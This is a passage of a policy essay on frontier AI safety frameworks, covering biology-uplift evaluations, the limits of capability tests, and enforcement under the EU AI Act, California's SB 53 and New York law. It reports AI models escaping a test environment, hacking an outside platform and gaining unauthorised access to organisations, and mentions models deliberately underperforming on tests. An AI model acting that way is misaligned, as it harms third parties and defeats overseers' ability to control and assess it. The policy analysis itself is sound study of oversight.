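The published evidence supports a fairly strong conclusion about how much the texts differ, but only weak conclusions about why they differ and how much the decisions differ. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. The three companies had different thresholds and used different words for them, but did much the same thing. Companies may agree more readily about biology than about other risks, since the danger is easy to recognise and adding a filter costs less than cancelling a release. A better comparison would give every company the same test results and ask what it would do.

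### Is variety the point?

Supporters of goal-based standards can reply that variety is a sign that the standards work. If every company met a standard in the same way, it might as well have prescribed the method. A company with ten vetted customers should not have to copy the safeguards of one with a hundred million users, just as nobody wanted a small unmanned gas platform to build the refuge that Piper Alpha needed. Variety also lets companies learn from each other. A company could score 54 percent by copying its rivals' best answers only because the companies had tried different things. And if every company used the same cyber test, a flaw in the test would mislead all of them at once.

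This is a good argument for different tests and safeguards, but a weaker one for different levels of acceptable risk. A poor refuge on one oil platform endangers that platform's crew, whereas a criminal who wants help with an attack can try every public AI model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Five strict companies therefore give the public limited protection if a sixth is lax. Google's policy states that its measures reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anterola and colleagues add that lax companies put commercial pressure on strict ones to relax. Google's and Anthropic's allowances for what rivals do would make relaxing easier.

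The argument from variety also assumes that each company has fitted its answer to its own circumstances. The operator of an unmanned platform could point to the absence of a crew. An AI company that measures its model against today's free models instead of the tools of 2021 can point out that the free models already exist. Others can then ask how many people use those models for attacks and whether the new model would add to that number. But if the company gives no reason, its answer lacks the explanation that a goal-based standard was supposed to bring with it.

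## Does the evidence measure what the standard is about?

Agreement about a measurement is not evidence that it tracks safety. Inspectors can agree on the height of a balcony rail without knowing how many falls it prevents. Similarly, if every AI company adopted the same biology test with the same pass mark, regulators could compare their results, but the test could still be the wrong one.

### Validity and reliability

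A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when somebody repeats it or a different person scores it. It has construct validity if its score tracks what it is supposed to measure (the construct). *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applied both ideas to the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's safety levels would be valid if they reflected the risk of catastrophe, and reliable if different evaluators put the same model at the same level.

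Some of the evidence for CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons, is more reliable than the rest. A set of virology questions with fixed answers should give a similar score each time. Expert ratings vary more, as the ratings from Anthropic's chemists did. Reliability matters most when a score is close to the pass mark. Mythos 5.1 passed one planning task by 0.01, so if its score varies by 0.03 between runs, it could have failed on a second run.

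Validity is harder to establish, because a high virology score shows that the model can answer virology questions, while CB-1 is about what people can do with its help. Another thousand questions would make the score more precise without showing whether a beginner could use the answers. What counts as help also matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, defines real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skills to the point of competence. By that definition, a model that doubles a beginner's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent provides almost no real uplift.

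### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

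The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Together, these tasks model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

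Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

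The trial was too small to rule out a large effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time. After the study ended, they also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because of limits on the materials they could supply. They did this before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI, and they reported it, which makes it less suspicious than such a late change would normally be.

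Tests on a computer produced very different results. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners who had access to AI models, including several used in the laboratory trial, were about four times as accurate as those who did not. The beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts had taken.

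| What the researchers measured | Result with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times the rate without AI | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Beginners' success on a typical laboratory task (estimate from pooled data) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Beginners' completion of all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable, since answering a question correctly is different from keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues also made the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Even so, using the computer-based result to predict the laboratory result would have led to a large overestimate. The trial's planners also expected too much, as did the experts and professional-standard forecasters they surveyed, who predicted completion rates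 of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think that AI had helped them less, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

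*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, attributes more of the failure to the models. It draws on the participants' conversations with AI and their notebooks for the DNA task. According to the original results, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which seemed to show that the rest had failed at the hands-on work.

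But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that many then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore up to 41 percent (12 of 29), about twice the 21 percent (12 of 56) under the original coding. The trial had its own validity problem, because requesting the right materials was a poor measure of knowing which ones to use.

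If all 60 had used a workable design and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since those who chose a workable design may also have been better in the laboratory. It still suggests that much of the barrier was bad advice, which newer models could correct.

### What the trial says about newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues warn against using its results to estimate the worst a leading model could do. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. These improvements make a larger effect more likely in a future trial, but they are improvements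 in advice given on a computer, and that kind of evidence misled forecasters the first time.

The results for the internet group will go out of date more slowly. METR points out that people had disagreed about how much beginners could do without AI, and that the trial now provides a baseline for judging later results. The finding that computer tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps in practice also remains useful, though the overstatement may be smaller for a model that gives better advice.

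Even a perfect measurement of laboratory success would not directly measure the harm that CB-1 is about. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. That estimate is a judgement, but it shows that the forecasters didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success. The trial may also have tested harder tasks than an attacker would need to do. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, which are the skills AI most clearly helped with.

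Developers are trying to make their tests more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images chosen for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday results. For other abilities, it is unclear what a more realistic test would be. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling a test of inventing new computational methods "a useful proxy" for scientific creativity. OpenAI is concerned that creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate", which also makes it difficult to check the proxy against an outcome.

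### What benchmark builders think of benchmarks

Even the people who build safety benchmarks may not rely on them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark developers, four in industry and one at a university. The developers worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, and none focused on weapons or hacking.

The five benchmark creators thought benchmarks could in principle measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone was using theirs. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether a model developer had adopted it. The industry participants judged the safety of their own products using red teaming, usage records and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One participant suspected that companies often publish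 safety benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign, and another worried that good scores give developers a false sense of safety.

They also knew that benchmarks go out of date, because models train on published questions and the meaning of harm changes. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and it gave each set of questions an estimated expiry date. The others had neither the money nor much incentive to do the same.

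The developer of a mental health benchmark found from the start that even psychiatric clinicians struggled to agree on what was harmful, and held repeated training sessions and rounds of scoring until they agreed well enough. Another participant considered disagreement informative, because a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean nothing in another. Training improves the benchmark if experts disagree because some of them are careless, but if they disagree because there is no single right answer, it makes the score more repeatable and less valid, since the score then measures only one view of harm.

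The interviews covered only five people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so they can't show how common any of this is. People who test for biological or cyber risk may work differently, and Anthropic, for example, does use question sets in its release decisions. The interviews are better evidence of how a benchmark can remain authoritative after its developer stops maintaining it.

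### From a failed test to a safe model

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, companies often conclude that it doesn't have that capability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions behind this conclusion.

The testers need to have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. A model that fails at planning a pathogen's release might still help someone poison a water supply. The test must also measure an ability that the harm requires, so that a model that fails can't cause the same harm by another route. And the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. They will have failed to do this if the model refuses, lacks a tool that an attacker would give it, or deliberately does badly. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often outscored beginners using AI, so even a trial with human participants can underestimate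 what a more skilled user would get from the same model.

The second assumption explains why a biology question set can be both useful and misleading. Someone who can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't guide a beginner through making one, so a low score is reassuring. But the laboratory trial found that a high score doesn't show that the model can guide the beginner. The result is therefore clear only when a model scores low. According to METR, leading models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer rule out the danger by themselves.

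Predicting what the next model will do takes further assumptions. Companies look for an early warning, such as a simpler skill that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can currently show that the simpler skill must come first, or that it will come early enough to leave time to act. If a company tests after every fourfold increase in computing power and both skills appear between two tests, the warning comes too late.

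Barnett and Thiergart think some of the assumptions could be justified for misuse by people, because testers can study what criminals know and give themselves better access to the model than criminals will have. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for an AI system acting by itself, which might find routes to harm that no human would. They still recommend running evaluations when the assumptions are unproven, because evaluations give useful information about what a model can do, but they object to using the results as proof of safety. Kasirzadeh raises a further problem with testing one model at a time, since several models that each stay below a threshold might exceed it when someone combines them.

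### Rules that lose touch with their purpose

A proxy can also be valid when a rule adopts it and become invalid later. *The governance misspecification problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, collects examples from other technologies. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials repeatedly raised the limit, which reached 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link many unrestricted computers together and outperform most supercomputers. The government kept limits of this type until 2006.

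A proxy can also fail because of its wording. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Within six years, the law was out of date. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act didn't apply because the player copied its music from a computer.

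Regulators of AI face both problems. A threshold based on training compute will miss dangerous models as developers learn to reach the same capabilities with less compute. Companies may also train models to score well on whatever test a rule names, which raises scores faster than the ability the test is meant to measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that replacing each failed test with a better one treats every failure as an isolated technical fault. It calls for oversight that can detect when its own measures are failing. The Institute for Law and AI suggests that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and allow for quick updates.

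### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is supposed to guard against bad proxies by making its author argue that the evidence supports the claim. This fails if the author only wants to satisfy the reader. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. The official Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

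Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. All the expected documents and signatures existed, so an auditor who checked only for those would have found little wrong.

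The Code of Practice has some defences against this. It requires a Model Report to include random samples and failure conditions, which give an official something to check besides the quality of the writing. These only help if the official uses them and the provider is willing to name conditions that might actually occur.

### Rough measures with a margin

Imperfect proxies can still be worth using. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but the limit is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely. If regulators demanded a perfectly valid test before acting, they would have no test to use.

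Regulators can allow for a proxy's error if they know how large it tends to be. Suppose several models had been tested with both a question set and a laboratory trial, and the share of beginners who succeeded in the trial was never more than 10 percentage points above the share predicted from the question score. A regulator willing to accept a 20 percent success rate could then set the pass mark at the score that corresponds to a predicted 10 percent. Kasirzadeh similarly argues for a larger safety buffer, so that a model moves to a stricter level while its estimated risk is still below the usual threshold.

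There is very little data for setting such a margin. A cautious company relying only on the 2025 trial would have to allow for the top of its statistical range, where AI makes beginners 2.62 times as likely to complete the core tasks. About 17 in 100 beginners would then succeed, up from 7, although the trial's central estimate is that AI made no improvement. That margin would apply only to models from mid-2025.

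METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks that companies use between trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run a trial. The proposal also relies on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which they can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

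A margin corrects for error of a known size, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Lowering the pass mark on a virology test won't identify a model that helps people carry out chemical attacks. A margin also does little if developers have trained their models on the test, because it was based on a relation between score and ability that no longer holds.

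## Can a regulator enforce criteria that the developer wrote?

A regulator can criticise a company's biology test, but to fine the company it must prove that the company broke the law. If the law only calls for an "appropriate" test, the regulator must say what an appropriate test would have been. The company can answer that nobody had told it this when it ran the test, an objection American lawyers call lack of fair notice.

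General Electric won with this defence in 1995, after the US Environmental Protection Agency fined it $25,000 over how it processed a contaminated solvent. An appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own rules as permissible, but cancelled the fine because a company reading those rules in good faith could not have worked out what the agency wanted. European law also requires penalties to be foreseeable, though the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a company may need legal advice to foresee them. A frontier AI company can afford that advice, but a lawyer can't tell it which virology score is too high if virologists haven't settled the question.

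### Four kinds of breach

How much this defence matters depends on what the company did wrong. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test each new model on 100 hacking tasks, and to add filters before release if the model solves more than 60.

| Breach | Example | What the regulator has to prove | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | The company never writes a framework | That the law covers the company and the framework doesn't exist | Usually easy |
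| A document not followed | The model solves 70 tasks and goes on sale without filters | What the framework promised and what the company did | Easy if the wording is clear and the records are available |
| An inadequate criterion | A model that solves 40 tasks is already dangerous | That the law required a limit below 60 | Very hard |
| An inadequate test | The testers withheld tools that any hacker would use | That the law required a better test and one was available | Hard, but a new test can supply evidence |

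To prove that the limit of 60 tasks was inadequate, the regulator needs a basis in law for how much risk the public should tolerate. It might succeed in an extreme case, for instance if the company's own experts had written that serious danger starts at 40 tasks. Otherwise, the regulator is disputing a value judgement that the law left to the company.

A bad test is somewhat easier to expose. If the model solves 50 tasks in the company's test but 90 when the regulator gives it tools the company left out, the original result was clearly misleading. The regulator still has to show that the company should have known to include those tools, perhaps because its competitors were already testing with them.

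A regulator with few staff will be tempted to pursue companies that fail to produce the required documents or break the commitments in them, because those cases are the easiest to win. This approach would miss a company that sets a dangerously high limit and stays within it.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The duties began a year earlier, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules also cover companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market.

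According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the AI Office can request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also request corrective measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing the model from the market.

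Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

The Commission can fine a developer on four grounds: breaking the relevant rules, withholding or misreporting information, refusing access to a model, and failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested. The Commission doesn't need to decide what level of risk is acceptable to prove that a developer refused to hand over documents or give access to a model.

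The last ground can also avoid the problem of fair notice. Suppose the AI Office evaluates the hacking model and concludes that it is dangerous at 40 tasks. If this gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can request filters. A provider that refuses can no longer say that it didn't know what the Commission wanted. It can still argue in court that the Commission had no good reason to request them, so the evaluation has to be convincing. The drawback is that the provider gets a warning before it risks that fine, and the model may stay on sale in the meantime.

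Providers can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Such negotiation could turn "appropriate" into a specific duty for one company within months. But the company would again have written the first draft, and would probably offer what it can easily deliver.

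Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission specifies the access it needs for an evaluation and sets a deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and at least the access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so the provider can't learn the questions and prepare the model for them.

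The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object that an expert lacks independence or skill.

In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach unless the provider rebuts it. In ordinary cases, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the time limit for fines, which is five years from the conduct, or from the end of the conduct if it continued.

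### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code of Practice doesn't give a provider a presumption of conformity, but it does make the regulator more predictable. The Commission promises in its guidelines to focus on whether signatories follow the Code and to give them "increased trust". According to Christoph, providers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and must give more detailed answers. Meta is the best-known provider that hasn't signed.

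For signatories, the AI Office therefore focuses on whether a company did what its documents describe. The Code makes this easier to check because it is more detailed than Article 55. An official can check whether a provider sent its framework within five business days, or whether the Model Report includes the random samples. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If a signatory skips part of the Code, the Commission still has to explain which legal duty the company failed to meet. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

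The Future of Life Institute argues that the Commission's trust in signatories makes other sources of information more important. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a formal alert if a majority of its members agree, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The European Commission also announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Insiders are probably the most likely to know that a company ignored its own framework, since outsiders see the framework and the finished product but not the decisions in between.

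### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission didn't name the companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received none because officials had already been in close contact with them.

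Sending questions to 30 companies at once is routine supervision, but OpenAI and Anthropic then came under more targeted scrutiny. During the summer, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Euronext, and later handed over documents voluntarily.

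*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, October 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in general terms that the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping control and whether people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission.

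In November, the Commission asked both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These are mostly questions of fact, and a sensible place to start. An incident gives the regulator evidence that it would otherwise have to produce through its own tests, because something happened that the company had presumably meant to prevent. It doesn't prove a breach, since even a careful risk assessment can miss an escape route. But the Commission would have a much stronger case if the company had never considered that a model under test might reach the internet, or had considered it and done nothing.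 The Commission could establish this from the records.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. On the record, a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said officials were assessing the replies. No formal proceeding was open on 6 December.

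If a case does open, the companies have a defence that doesn't depend on any threshold, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures. The exemption should help a company less if the model it was testing was already on sale. The companies might also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its power to impose fines began. That argument wouldn't apply to a failure that continued after that date.

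### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

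The Commission's workload has also grown. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the summer's amendments to the AI Act made the Commission the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Staff who have to handle complaints about chatbots have less time to rerun biology tests.

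Uuk reports on an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, similarly complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

A regulator could enforce such criteria without hiring hundreds of officials by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop on such "embedded evaluations" in January 2027. The evaluators would be independent of the provider but would have employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

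An evaluator who can read incident records and talk to staff could find out whether the company followed its framework, which is hard to establish from a Model Report. The evaluator could also spot a weak test before the company relied on it. But someone who works alongside a company's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions, and the AI Office is asking whether evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. It is also asking what they may publish, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and how the report should show that something is missing. If the company can remove any finding it dislikes without the report showing the omission, the public will learn little more than it does from a system card.

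### American laws that hold companies to their word

California and New York have tried to avoid arguments about what "appropriate" means by passing laws that require the largest frontier developers to write a safety framework and comply with it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full set of duties applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outside evaluators. They must implement the framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

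SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that meets the revenue test, so a single penalty would hurt mainly through publicity.

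New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. When it takes effect, which is due to happen on 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

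The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that rule to a company that fully complied with a reckless framework, but the state would have had to persuade the court to accept its reading of "unreasonable". The agreed amendments removed the ban, so New York lost most of its ability to challenge a criterion for being too lax.

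The regulator still has a strong answer to the fair-notice defence, because a company can hardly claim that it had no notice of a promise it wrote itself. The company can, however, dispute what the promise meant.

### The complaint about OpenAI's coding model

That dispute arose within six weeks of California's SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release violated SB 53. It argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving its operators or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

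OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

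The two readings lead to different results for the same model.

| Model | Safeguards needed on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards needed on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability, no long-range autonomy | Yes | No |
| High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |

Under OpenAI's reading, the outcome therefore depends on a second measurement, that of long-range autonomy. There is no agreed test for this, so OpenAI used proxies and also decided whether they were good enough. A complaint that the company didn't follow its own document then becomes a complaint that its test was inadequate, which is much harder to prove.

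Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He also pointed out that OpenAI could have changed the framework before the release. That second point is a good one about conduct, since a company that notices an ambiguity in its own safety rules can resolve it before it has a model ready to release, but it doesn't settle what the old wording meant.

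Courts have no obvious rule for deciding such a case, because under SB 53 the company is both the author of the words and the defendant. In contract law, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. When a state seeks to punish someone, however, they tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would also help OpenAI if the complaint was about its statements on its own compliance.

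After the complaint, California's Department of Justice told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could publish its argument and alert the attorney general, but SB 53 gave it no right to sue OpenAI over the release. The episode therefore gave other companies no court ruling on how to read an ambiguous framework.

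### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises in its safety framework not to release a model if more than 5 percent of attempted attacks get past its filters. Another promises only "robust safeguards". Both run the same test, find that 8 percent of attacks get through, and release their models. The first company has broken its promise and may owe California $1 million. The second has probably done nothing unlawful, although its filters are no better and buyers know less about them.

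California's SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its criteria, so a company could in principle relax a limit, release a model the next day, and explain the change a few weeks later. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty five months after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not be the reason, since xAI may have been following the EU's Code. Zhu's study of policy revisions also doesn't establish why companies weakened their commitments.

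Some pressures favor specific criteria. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses thresholds, so the developer can't leave this out entirely. A company that replaces a number with an adjective has to publish a justification that journalists and rivals can read. In the EU, the Code requires "measurable" risk tiers, and the AI Office could object to a tier that nobody can measure. A specific promise can also appeal to customers, and a bank choosing between the two companies above might well prefer the one that told it about the 5 percent.

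These pressures are weakest for danger thresholds, where precision would be most useful. A company gains little commercially from publishing the exact score at which its model becomes dangerous, and if it gets the score wrong, it has created evidence against itself. American law rewards it for writing down commitments it is certain to keep, such as an annual review. Companies would have less incentive to be vague if a vague framework itself violated SB 53, but the statute doesn't say how specific a threshold has to be.

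### What happened when New York City required a number

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how enforcement works when a law does specify what to measure. It concerns fairness in hiring, not safety, and the tools it covers are far simpler than frontier models. But it has applied since July 2023, so there are results to examine.

An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, the same comparison used in the federal four-fifths guideline. A group selected three-quarters as often as the most selected group scores 0.75. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex,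 by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women.

The law specifies which ratio to calculate but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.75 complies as fully as one whose tool scores 0.98, as long as it publishes the figure. Other discrimination law still applies, and a low published ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. An employer may therefore prefer to publish nothing and risk a penalty. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but each day of use can count as a separate violation.

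In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find.

The researchers couldn't tell whether this was mass disobedience. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other factors. An employer that decides its tool is merely one consideration among several needs no audit and doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision. A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or has broken the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

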